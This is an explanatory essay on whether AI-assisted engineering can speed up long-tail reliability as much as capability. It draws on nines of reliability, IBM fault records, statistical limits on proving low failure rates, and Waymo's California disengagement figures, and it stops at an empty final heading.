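# Can AI-assisted engineering speed up long-tail reliability as much as it speeds up capability?

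## What reliability is, and why a working demonstration is the easy part

Reliability engineering deals with how often systems fail. Civil engineers use it for bridges and hardware engineers for computer chips. Lyu's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 1990s handbook, gives the standard definition of software reliability: the probability that a program runs without failure for a specified time in a specified environment. The time and environment both matter because a program that runs for an hour on clean test data may still fail during a month of use by real customers.

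AI systems now do some of this engineering themselves, writing code, running experiments, searching for faults and proposing repairs. This AI-assisted engineering speeds up the development of new abilities, and researchers have tried to measure by how much at the AI laboratories. It is less clear whether it also speeds up the slower job of making a system fail so rarely that people can trust it where a failure might kill someone.

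### Capability, reliability and nines

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time, which is what a demonstration or an average test score shows. Reliability is how rarely the system fails over many uses in the conditions where it will be used. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 about a Waymo ride he took around Palo Alto in about 2014. The car drove perfectly and Karpathy thought the product was very close, but it then took a long time. One faultless ride is good evidence of capability, but it isn't enough to tell a car that crashes once every hundred rides from one that crashes once every million.

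The software counterpart is a chatbot that answers a question correctly today and gets it wrong tomorrow. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 prompts that people find easy, with repeated runs and closely related variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time across a family of variants. Each prompt came from a set that at least one model had already failed, so models are probably more reliable in ordinary use.

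Engineers count reliability in nines. Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, such as going from 99% success to 99.9%. A fleet of cars that goes from one injury crash per 100,000 miles to one per million has gained a nine. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on how the company runs large services, calculates that 99.99% reliability allows 52.56 minutes of downtime in a year, or 250 failed requests on a day with 2.5 million. Another nine would reduce those 250 failures to 25.

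The later nines are hard partly because of the long tail, the many kinds of failure that are each rare but together make up much of the remaining risk. A bystander directing traffic by hand can cause one on the road, and a payment service timing out halfway through a transaction can cause one in software. Suppose 1,000 faults remain and each causes a thousandth of the failures. Repairing one cuts the failure rate by 0.1%, so engineers have to repair 900 to gain a nine.

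Engineers also have to see failures before they can fix them, which takes exposure, the amount of real use in which failures have had a chance to appear. A fault that occurs once in a million miles is unlikely to have appeared in a test car that has driven 50,000 miles. A web service that handles 2.5 million requests a day will have a one-in-a-million fault two or three times a day on average.

### How small errors add up

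Even a small error rate per step can make a long task likely to fail. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes t steps with probability p^t. From this, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives ln(s)/ln(p) as the number of steps at which the probability of success falls to s.

| Success per step | Steps at even odds | Chance of finishing 70 steps |
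|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 49% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 93% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99.3% |

A system that is 99% reliable per step has about a 50% chance of getting through 70 steps. Each extra nine of per-step reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, lets the system complete a task ten times as long with the same odds.

The same thing happens when parts run side by side. Lyu gives the example of a military computer system whose hardware alone should run for 125.9 hours between failures. Adding two programs, each with a predicted 2.52 failures per hour, cuts that figure to 11.9 minutes.

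The formula assumes that every step is equally risky and that the system never catches its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested how real language models depart from these assumptions. They gave each model a list of words with numbers attached, told it which words to look up, and asked it to keep a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but without written-out reasoning, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 steps. Part of the cause was the models' own earlier errors. When the researchers planted errors in the earlier answers, later answers got worse. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect, and one of them, GPT-5, completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

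Long tasks can still succeed even though the chance of error compounds with each step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports completing such a task by splitting it into the smallest possible pieces and having each agent handle one at a time. By the formula above, an even chance of finishing a million steps without error requires fewer than one uncorrected error in about 1.4 million steps. That is very high reliability to get from fallible agents, but the method needs a task that can be split this way, and it isn't obvious that driving through traffic can be.

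### The march of nines

Karpathy explains the long wait after his perfect ride by what he calls the march of nines. A demo that works 90% of the time has the first nine. The second nine is 99%, the third is 99.9%, and "every single nine is the same amount of work." He dates the first self-driving demos to the 1980s, citing a truck that drove itself at Carnegie Mellon University in 1986. He says the team went through two or three nines in his five years at Tesla, which works out to 20 to 30 months each. He expects the same pattern in production software, where a single mistake can leak the Social Security numbers of millions of people.

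This is a practitioner's rule of thumb with no dataset behind it, and Karpathy isn't sure whether it was two nines or three. Other estimates are higher. Google warns that one increment of reliability may cost 100 times as much as the one before. The Technium's *The March of Nines*, a blog essay on the idea, reports both the folklore that each nine costs the same and a harsher version in which each costs ten times more than the last, and so more than all the earlier ones together. According to the essay, a team needs a new method or a new organization to reach the next nine, and can't get there by doing more of what it already does.

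Some of this disagreement is about what to count. Google's costs include spare machines and the features that engineers didn't build because they were busy with reliability. A company can buy spare machines without waiting years for them, so a nine that costs ten times as much might take no longer to reach if the company can spend the money all at once. More money won't help much where the work has to happen in sequence or wait for something.

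Patel raised a different objection, that self-driving teams spent much of their decade building basic perception and common sense, which newer AI models already have, so the next products might not need a decade. Karpathy was not fully persuaded. He thinks current models still have many gaps to fill, and that general software work can go wrong in far more ways than driving can.

### How reliable are human drivers?

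For driving, the natural target is the human driver. Alyssa Vance, who has worked on AI for restaurant drive-throughs, estimated how reliable that driver is. The United States has about one road death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, about one decision in 10 billion is fatal, which is ten nines of reliability. Vance compared this with a text-generation system that researchers had pushed to 99.997%, about five nines short of the human driver.

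The first input, the death rate, holds up well. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, and *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, projects 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. The second input, the number of decisions per mile, is a guess. Ten decisions per mile gives nine nines, and a thousand gives eleven. The estimate also counts only fatal errors, although most bad driving decisions cause minor damage or none. Vance called the figures rough and claimed only that humans were many orders of magnitude ahead.

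The same drivers get a different number of nines when the unit changes. The Technium counts per mile and gets six nines for injury crashes and eight for deaths. It also rates Waymo's cars, when remote staff help them, as 90% safer than people. Patel's figure is one mistake every 400,000 miles or every seven years, which is between five and six nines per mile. The two halves of that figure agree only for someone who drives about 57,000 miles a year. A count of nines therefore means little without its unit and its definition of failure. Gains are easier to compare, because a tenfold cut in injury crashes adds one nine whether you count per mile or per trip.

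### Four steps, two of them at a desk

Engineers improve reliability by repeating four steps. They find a failure, diagnose it, repair it, and confirm that the repair works and breaks nothing else. Google describes the first three as "looking for, tracking down, and fixing" deviations from the target. An example of the fourth is canarying, in which Google first releases a new version to a small share of users. Google says the people who build features and the people who keep services running regularly argue about how large that share should be and how long to wait.

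Diagnosis and repair are mostly desk work, and AI can clearly help engineers read the logs, reproduce the fault and change the code. But finding a rare failure and confirming that it has been fixed both require long periods of operation, which faster programming doesn't shorten. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would encounter a failure that occurs once per million miles about every ten days. It would encounter one that occurs once per 100 million miles about every two years and nine months, and after the repair it would have to drive a comparable distance without a recurrence to provide good evidence that the repair worked.

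There are two ways to shorten or avoid this wait. One is to use a larger fleet. With 10,000 cars, the wait would fall to about 100 days, but there would be ten times as many unproven cars on the road. The other is to use an automatic check, such as a test or proof checker, that can separate right results from wrong ones without waiting for real use. Where a good check exists, finding and confirming become desk work too. How often one exists is probably the most important thing to know about any particular system.

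### Two meanings of "lag"

People who say that reliability lags capability may mean that it follows capability after a fixed delay, improving at the same rate, or that it improves more slowly, so the gap widens.

The clearest measured case of a fixed delay comes from METR, a research organization that tests AI agents. METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes with a given probability. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, but the two doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 and 207 days. At that rate, agents reach 80% reliability on tasks of a given length 14 to 18 months after earlier agents reached 50%.

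METR had too few tasks to measure very high success rates with confidence. Ord (2025) estimated them in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, using a simple model in which an agent runs a constant risk of failing for each minute the task would take a human. In this model, the tasks an agent can complete 99% of the time are about 1/70 as long as those it can complete 50% of the time. If these lengths double every seven months, agents reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after they reach 50%, and each additional nine takes about two more years.

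A made-up example shows the difference between the two kinds of lag. Suppose the 50% horizon starts at 70 minutes and grows tenfold every two years, while the 99% horizon starts at one minute. If the lag is a fixed delay, the 99% horizon also grows tenfold every two years. If the lag is a slower growth rate, the 99% horizon takes longer to grow tenfold, say four years.

| Year | 50% horizon | 99% horizon, fixed delay | 99% horizon, slower rate |
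|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 min | 1 min | 1 min |
| 4 | 7,000 min | 100 min | 10 min |
| 8 | 700,000 min | 10,000 min | 100 min |

In the third column, the 99% horizon is always a little under four years behind. In the last column, the wait keeps growing as tasks get longer, from over seven years for 70-minute tasks to over eleven years for 7,000-minute tasks.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the assumption of constant risk and accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data and found that the risk per minute seemed to fall as a task went on. With his typical value for AI agents, the 99% horizon is roughly 1/1,200 of the 50% horizon, instead of the 1/70 implied by constant risk. Another curve, which fits slightly better, gives a 99% horizon 20 times longer than Hamilton's. Ord now calls these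 horizons "deeply uncertain."

The risk may not even fall during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of this kind can't show whether it does, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve. Running the same task repeatedly helps, but only if the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be without the later steps. In four experiments on two open models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first ones, so this condition didn't hold.

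The length of the delay is therefore very uncertain. We can be somewhat more confident that the delay is fixed, at least for these tasks, because the shape of Hamilton's curve barely changed as models improved. But *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured properties such as consistency across repeated runs and found only small reliability gains over 24 months of model releases, which looks more like a slower rate of improvement than a fixed delay.

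AI-assisted engineering could turn a stable lag between capability and reliability into a growing one. Suppose that without AI help, adding a nine of reliability and increasing the 50% horizon tenfold each take 24 months. If AI help cuts both to eight months, the lag shrinks to a third of its former length. If it cuts the capability gain to eight months but the nine only to 16, capability improves three times as fast as before and reliability only 1.5 times as fast, so the lag grows.

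The question is by what factor AI help shortens the calendar time for each added nine of reliability, compared with each gain in capability. For any given system, the answer depends heavily on how much of the time per nine goes to desk work and how much to waiting for failures to appear.

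## IBM's fault records and the mathematics of rare failures

How long it takes to add another nine of reliability depends on how often each remaining fault causes problems. Few organizations have published measurements of this, but in 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, a study of faults in the company's mainframe software. He wanted to know whether customers should install fixes for faults that hadn't yet affected them.

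A fault is a flaw in the code, and a failure is an occasion when the flaw makes the program misbehave. One fault may cause thousands of failures or none.

### How unequal the faults were

Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, report that Adams went through every failure report for nine of IBM's most widely used products over several years and traced each one to its origin. They reproduce his table, which sorts the faults by how long one user would run the program, on average, before meeting them. These are the averages for the nine products:

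| Average use before the fault causes a failure | Share of all faults | Share of the failures users see |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

A third of the faults were so rare that each would affect a given user about once in 5,000 years. IBM could see these faults only because it had many customers. If 5,000 machines run all the time, a 5,000-year fault appears on one of them about once a year. The share of faults in this rarest class ranged only from 31.2% to 34.3% across products as different as an operating system and a COBOL compiler.

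The two rarest classes of fault account for 61.6% of the repairs but 2.9% of the failures, while the two most frequent account for 1.4% of the repairs and 53.7% of the failures. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive repair comes from a small number of high-rate faults, which users find early in a product's life. He thought that once the code had been in use for hundreds of months, the typical customer would do better to install most repairs only after the fault had caused a problem.

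One reason to wait is that repairs can do harm. In *Zero-Defect Software*, Mills (1993) cites Adams for the figure that at least 15% of repairs introduce a new fault. Cobb and Mills go further, writing that most of the failures Adams traced came from earlier attempts at repair. Because 15 new faults per 100 repairs adds little to the total, both claims can be true only if the new faults cause failures unusually often. Both claims also help the case for Cleanroom, a method Cobb and Mills were promoting in which programmers argue logically that their code is correct instead of debugging it. The 15% figure is the safer one to use.

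Adams's table also shows roughly how much repair work each nine takes. If engineers could repair the faults from most to least frequent, they would gain the first nine by repairing 16% of them. The second nine would take another 48%, three times as many repairs. Where programmers' time is the bottleneck, AI help with repairs should therefore be worth more for the second nine than for the first.

But engineers have to find the faults first. They can run the program the way users do (usage testing), which mostly finds frequent faults, or work through the code systematically, which finds both frequent and rare ones. Mills calculates from Adams's data that fixing a fault found by usage testing improves the time between failures 30 times as much as fixing one found by working through the code. Cobb and Mills had earlier put the ratio at 21, but the figures in the table give 30.

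An AI system that reads code looking for bugs resembles the systematic search, so at first most of what it finds will hardly matter to users. Once the more frequent faults are gone and only the three rarest classes remain, the same calculation gives a ratio below two, and usage testing needs centuries of running time to reveal a typical fault. Systematic search therefore looks much better for the later nines of reliability, provided the searcher can recognize a fault when it reaches one.

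The number of faults a search finds is a poor measure of what it has achieved. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, describe a study of two releases of a large commercial system with many hundreds of modules. Almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that then had almost no failures in operation. Perhaps the testers had tested those modules more thoroughly, but the study had no record of testing effort. One system doesn't establish a general rule, but this result is a good reason to be careful with reports of how many bugs an AI tool has found.

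Adams's data are also old, and there is little to check them against. In *What do we know about software reliability?*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Jones (2020) calls the data set tiny but one of the few public ones that record usage. IBM had usage data because it charged customers by machine use. Most fault records contain no measure of use, so nobody can turn them into failure rates.

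### Why the failure rate falls slowly

In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), Bishop and Bloomfield worked out how high the failure rate can still be after a given amount of use, even if engineers repair every fault the first time it causes a failure.

Take a fault that causes failures at random, at an average rate of r per mile. The chance that it causes none in t miles is exp(-rt). If it has caused none, it is still in the program and still fails at rate r. If it has caused one, the engineers have removed it. On average, then, after t miles the fault contributes this much to the failure rate:

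r · exp(-rt)

A frequent fault contributes little because it has almost certainly gone. A very rare fault contributes little because it seldom fails. The worst case is somewhere between them, and calculus locates it. The derivative with respect to r is exp(-rt)·(1 - rt), which is zero when r = 1/t. Putting that rate back into the formula gives 1/(e·t), where e is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more than this on average, whatever its rate, so a system that started with N faults has an expected failure rate of at most:

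N/(e·t)

Suppose a self-driving system starts with 100 faults. After one million miles, the ceiling on its failure rate is 36.8 failures per million miles, or one every 27,000 miles. After ten million miles, it is 3.7 per million, or one every 270,000 miles. Each further guaranteed nine takes ten times the total mileage of the one before, so the next takes 100 million miles. This is compatible with Karpathy's impression that every nine takes about the same time, as long as the fleet's total mileage also grows tenfold in that time.

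The formula gives a ceiling, and the real failure rate is usually lower. A system reaches the ceiling only if all its faults have the same rate and that rate equals 1/t. Bishop and Bloomfield also consider faults whose rates are spread evenly across powers of ten, with as many between one failure per 1,000 miles and one per 10,000 as between one per 10,000 and one per 100,000. The system's failure rate then falls in proportion to 1/t, so each extra nine of reliability still takes ten times as much use. If the fault rates span five powers of ten, the system's failure rate is 4.2 times lower than the ceiling.

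Bishop and Bloomfield compared the ceiling with several sets of records. One came from an experiment in which three separately written versions of a program had 31 distinct faults between them. Most of the times between failures were longer than the minimum that the ceiling guarantees, and the one that fell far short resulted from a fault that a repair had introduced. In records from telephone switches in the field, the time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the minimum. Starting from a failure rate of about one a day, a refined version of the theory predicted the later rate of about one a year to within a factor of three.

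The switches did worse than expected when customers installed them at new sites, where different settings and patterns of use triggered faults that had never appeared at earlier sites. In the theory, when a system is put to a new kind of use, t starts again close to zero for the faults specific to that use. A driverless car service that opens in a snowy city would face the same problem with snow-related faults, however many miles it had driven in the desert.

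### When rare faults outnumber frequent ones

The tenfold rule depends on how many rare faults there are. Suppose the density of faults with rate r is proportional to r^-(1+a), where a larger a means more rare faults relative to frequent ones (a heavier tail). Summing the contributions r·exp(-rt) over all faults then gives a failure rate after total use t that is proportional to the integral of r^-a · exp(-rt) over all rates. For any a below 1, substituting x = rt shows that this integral is proportional to t^(a-1), so total use has to grow by a factor of 10^(1/(1-a)) to gain a nine.

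| a | Failure rate is proportional to | Growth in total use for one nine |
|---|---|---|
| -1 | t^-2 | 3.2 times |
| 0 | t^-1 | 10 times |
| 0.2 | t^-0.8 | 18 times |
| 0.5 | t^-0.5 | 100 times |
| 0.8 | t^-0.2 | 100,000 times |

With a = 0.5, a team that reached its current failure rate at one million miles needs 100 million miles to cut that rate tenfold and ten billion to cut it a hundredfold. No fleet could sustain that growth for long.

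This is consistent with the ceiling of N/(e·t), even though the ceiling falls tenfold for every tenfold increase in use. A tail with *a* ≥ 0 would contain an unlimited number of ever rarer faults if it went on forever, but a real program has a limited number. Its failure rate can therefore fall slowly for a long time while staying under a very high ceiling, and it must fall faster once use has exposed even the rarest faults. A system that operates in the open world may face so many rare situations that this faster decline never happens in practice.

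Adams's table gives some idea of a realistic value for a. The failure rates of adjacent classes differ by a factor of about 3.2. Among the most frequent faults, each step to a rarer class multiplies the number of faults by 2.5, which corresponds to a = 0.8. Among the rarest, it multiplies the number by only 1.2, or a = 0.15. The tail is heavy at first and then gets lighter, roughly as it would if the logarithms of the failure rates followed a bell curve. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, propose that program structure produces roughly this shape, and show that it allows a less pessimistic ceiling.

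We can apply the formula directly to Adams's eight classes. If IBM had repaired every fault for all its customers at the first failure, it would have reached the first nine at about 140 years of use, added up over all customers, and the second at about 2,400 years, 17 times as much. With 10,000 machines running constantly, the first nine would have taken five days and the second about three months. Further nines would look easier by this method, but only because the table stops at 5,000 years and real products may well contain rarer faults.

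Other evidence suggests that the tail can be heavy. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini compared how long engineers had tested programs with the time between failures that the testing achieved. Bishop and Bloomfield cite them for the observation that the ratio of testing time to time between failures keeps rising as testing goes on. If the failure rate fell in proportion to 1/t, the ratio would stay constant.

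### What faster repair can change

All of this assumes that engineers repair each fault instantly and perfectly the first time it causes a failure. Real engineers are slower and make mistakes, so AI help could enter the formula through faster and more accurate repairs.

AI could help with diagnosis. If a fault has to cause d failures before anyone works out what is wrong, the ceiling becomes N·d/(e·t). An AI system that could diagnose every fault from a single failure, when engineers used to need five, would lower the ceiling fivefold, a gain of about 0.7 of a nine. A team can make this gain only once, because d can't go below one.

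Another is the delay before a repair reaches users. Suppose a fleet drives three million miles between the first failure and the repair. A fault is gone by t only if it first caused a failure at least three million miles earlier, so t in the formula becomes t minus three million. This raises the ceiling by 43% at ten million miles and by 3% at 100 million. For a fleet of constant size, quick repair therefore matters a lot early on and very little later. For a fast-growing fleet, the delay keeps mattering because the fleet drives more and more miles in the same number of weeks.

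Making changes faster can increase the harm from bad repairs. A new fault has had little use in which to be found, so it can add up to 1/(e·u) to the failure rate, where u is the use since the repair that introduced it. After ten million miles of use, a fault introduced a million miles ago can contribute as much as ten of the original ones. Bishop and Bloomfield point out that this effect fades with further use, but that requires the team to stop adding new faults. If AI help triples the number of changes and the share of bad ones stays at 15%, the system will have three times as many recent faults at any moment. To prevent that increase, AI help would also have to lower the share of bad changes.

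Reducing N, the number of faults, offers the biggest opportunity to improve reliability. If engineers remove 90% of the faults before they cause any failures, without favoring the frequent ones, the failure rate falls by a factor of ten, adding a nine of reliability without any exposure. If they could then find and remove 90% of the rest, they would gain another nine. AI-assisted engineering could help a great deal with this, given a good automatic check.

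### Proving a low failure rate by testing

Showing that a system is reliable can take longer than making it reliable. Suppose a system has a probability p of failing in each use. The chance of n uses with no failure is (1-p)^n. If that chance is below 5%, a run of n successes is good evidence that the failure rate is lower than p. Solving (1-p)^n = 0.05 for small p gives about 3/n, which is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n uses without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 99% limit is about 4.6/n.

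In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this to self-driving cars. The death rate for American drivers was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

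That is the easiest version of the test, because it assumes no deaths. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles, so it would almost always fail. Even a fleet with an 80% lower death rate would have a 45% chance of at least one death over that distance. After one death, the standard statistical limit rises, so the fleet would need about 435 million miles to show the same thing.

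Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars would have to drive to measure the failure rate to within 20%, and to show that it is 20% lower than the human rate. The years in the table are for the same 100 cars.

| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
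| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Waymo's fleet is now far larger than 100 cars, so it can drive the required miles in fewer years, but the number of miles required is the same. The table also shows that evidence about injuries arrives about 70 times faster than evidence about deaths. A team could use injuries as a guide to deaths, but it would have to assume that the two fall together. A car could in principle cause fewer minor injuries and still make a rare fatal mistake.

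The target also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock note that the death rate from human driving fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicles.

Mills holds that after any correction to the software, testers have to start certifying the program again "with no use of previous testing results." If RAND's imaginary fleet received new software every month, it would drive about 1.8 million miles on each version, just enough to compare its crash rate with the human rate but less than half of what the same comparison for injuries requires. If faster AI-assisted development led to weekly releases, the fleet would drive about 420,000 miles on each version, too few even to compare crash rates. Mills's rule is stricter than common sense, since most updates leave most of the program unchanged. But because 15% of repairs introduce a fault, a team can't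 assume that the old miles still count in full.

The problem is harder in aviation, where the usual target for an airliner's most dangerous failures is about one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on a single computer. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods can't establish reliability at this level. They also found that models that extrapolate from the failures seen so far still require excessive testing.

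Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by a different route. Suppose you start with no opinion about a program's failure rate and treat every rate as equally likely. If the program then runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is t/(t+s), so it has an even chance of lasting another t hours. After a thousand hours without failure, it will probably run for several hundred more, but it has only about a one-in-a-million chance of running for another billion. Littlewood's general conclusion in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* is that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest."

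### Evidence other than failure-free use

These results concern what testing can show by itself. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes a comment by Strigini that the RAND report's conclusion is right if the only evidence of safety is how far the car has driven without an accident. Engineers usually have other evidence, and the disagreement is over how much it is worth.

Engineers may know something about how many faults remain. In *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, Bishop and Bloomfield extend their theory to turn such an estimate into a worst-case chance of surviving a given period of use. This helps a lot with ordinary software, but an airliner needs an extraordinarily good estimate. With one remaining fault, the ceiling of N/(e·t) reaches one failure per billion hours only after 368 million hours of use. If the engineers could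 justify a 99% chance of no faults and a 1% chance of one, the expected number of faults would be 0.01 and 3.7 million hours would be enough. So the argument works when there is strong evidence that the program is perfect, which testing can't supply but a formal proof might.

Redundancy is another option. Suppose two teams write separate programs for the same job, and the system fails only when both programs fail. If each program fails in one hour out of 100,000 and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Engineers would then need to test each program only for the one-in-100,000 rate, which is within their reach.

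That calculation assumes the two programs fail independently. If just 1% of one program's failures coincide with a failure of the other, the system fails once in ten million hours, which is a thousand times worse. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for it aren't strong enough either. In the three-version experiment that Bishop and Bloomfield analyzed, some of the 31 faults were present in more than one version. Redundancy still helps, but nobody knows how much. AI makes it easier to write a second or third version, though versions from the same model would probably share more mistakes than versions from separate teams.

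Engineers can also make the design easier to analyze. In *Design for Validation*, written at NASA, Johnson and Butler recommend using few interacting components that fail in simple ways, so that a mathematical model can cover them. Formal specification and verification, in which engineers show mathematically that a design does what it should, are also practical only if the designers plan for them. This is good advice for a flight computer, but it is harder to follow for a large neural network that learned to drive from examples, because nobody chose its internal parts or knows all the ways they can fail.

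Kalra and Paddock suggest supplementing road mileage with simulation, tests of specific scenarios and pilot programs. Engineers can simulate rare events more often than they occur on the road and then correct the statistics for the difference, but the accuracy of the result depends on how well the simulator models the world.

A further approach is to combine the other evidence with the mileage in one calculation. Reliability researchers have developed conservative Bayesian methods for this. The engineers state only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation assumes the worst about everything they left open. Suppose they are 90% sure, before any driving, that the car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The worst case consistent with this is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly a tenth of the human one, and a 10% chance that it is just above the human one, where accident-free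 miles have the most trouble ruling it out. The odds that the car is safer than a human start at 9 to 1. After n miles without a death, they are at least:

9 · exp(0.9·h·n)

Here h is the human death rate per mile. The odds reach 19 to 1, or 95%, after 76 million miles. This is a little over a quarter of RAND's 275 million, although the two 95% figures don't mean quite the same thing. The reduction depends entirely on the starting belief. If that belief is 50% instead of 90%, the car needs 300 million miles, which is more than RAND's figure.

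It is difficult to find a basis for a 90% belief. For the first version of a new system, there may be no good one. For an update, the obvious basis is the previous version's record, together with evidence that the change did no harm. If AI-assisted engineering can supply evidence of no harm quickly, by rerunning every past failure and checking everything the change could affect, much of the old version's operating record could count towards the new one, instead of the record starting from zero.

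## California's disengagement reports from 2015 to 2025

Few public records show how often an AI system fails from year to year, but California has one for self-driving cars. From 2014, the state's rules required companies testing these cars on public roads to report how far the cars drove themselves and how often the self-driving system disengaged. Claims Journal's *California Releases Autonomous Mileage Reports Car Makers Love to Hate* (2020) describes the figures as selective but the only standardized public measure of the technology in the United States.

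### What companies had to report

The reports count disengagements, events in which a test car leaves self-driving mode or its safety driver takes over. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a company had to report only those in which the car detected a failure in its own technology or safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. For each one, the company stated the type of road, the cause in plain language, and who or what had started the disengagement. It also reported each car's monthly self-driven miles. The reporting year ran from December through November.

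Miles per disengagement is the self-driven mileage divided by the number of reported disengagements. In 2020 Waymo's cars drove 628,839 miles with 21 disengagements, or 29,945 miles per disengagement.

The word "required" left a lot to the companies' judgment. According to Waymo (2016), cars in Google's self-driving project, soon to become Waymo, went in and out of self-driving mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. The project reported 124 of those events.

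### Waymo's figures year by year

| Year | Self-driven test miles | Reported disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 424,331 | 341 | 1,244 |
| 2016 | 635,868 | 124 | 5,128 |
| 2017 | 352,500 | 63 | 5,596 |
| 2018 | 1,271,587 | about 115 | 11,017 |
| 2019 | 1.45 million | about 110 | 13,219 |
| 2020 | 628,839 | 21 | 29,945 |
| 2021 | 2.3 million | 292 | about 7,900 |
| 2023 | 3,669,962 | 212 | 17,311 |
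| 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |

The first two rows come from Waymo's filing, and the 2015 row covers 14 months. The 2017 count is from Claims Journal's *Waymo Robot Cars Need Little Human Help as GM Makes Big Leap* (2018). The 2018 count is The Robot Report's mileage divided by Waymo's published rate. The 2019 count is calculated the same way, with the mileage from a news story carried by thevergetoday. The 2020 figures are from Crowe's *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (2021). The 2023 figures are from The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024). The 2025 figures are from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*.

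The press figures for 2021 conflict. A story carried by techyes gives both 0.126 disengagements per 1,000 miles and one per 7,200 miles, but a rate of 0.126 works out to one per 7,900 miles. The 7,900-mile figure also fits the 2.3 million test miles in Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *California DMV stats reveal autonomous driving safety efforts*.

From 2015 to 2020, miles per disengagement rose by a factor of 24, doubling about every 13 months on average. That is a gain of 1.4 nines, or one nine every 43 months, which is slower than the 20 to 30 months per nine that Karpathy's recollection of Tesla implies.

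The 13-month doubling time depends a good deal on the endpoints. Miles per disengagement quadrupled in the first year, so starting from 2016 gives a doubling time of 19 months. The 2020 figure is based on only 21 disengagements, so allowing for chance, the underlying figure could be anywhere between about 20,000 and 48,000 miles.

Most of the first-year jump came from a drop in failures that Waymo's cars detected in themselves, such as a broken wire between the main and backup computers or an odd sensor reading, rather than from better driving. Waymo counted these failures separately from safety takeovers by drivers. The self-detected failures fell by 89%, from 0.64 to 0.07 per 1,000 miles, while safety takeovers fell by only 19%, from 0.16 to 0.13.

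According to The Robot Report, Waymo's system started 21 disengagements in 2023 and safety drivers started 191. That is one per 175,000 miles and one per 19,000 miles, respectively. In 2015 the rates were roughly one per 1,600 miles and one per 6,300 miles. Over those eight years, failures that the car could detect itself became about 110 times rarer, a gain of two nines, while driver takeovers became three times rarer, a gain of half a nine.

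The categories in the two years don't match exactly, and by 2023 Waymo was driving on harder streets, which probably held back the driver figure more than the other. Still, the pattern is consistent with automatic checks making reliability work faster. A broken connection sets off an alarm and leaves a log that shows engineers where to look, but when a driver grabs the wheel because the car seems to be ignoring a cyclist, someone first has to work out whether anything was wrong.

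### The figures stop rising

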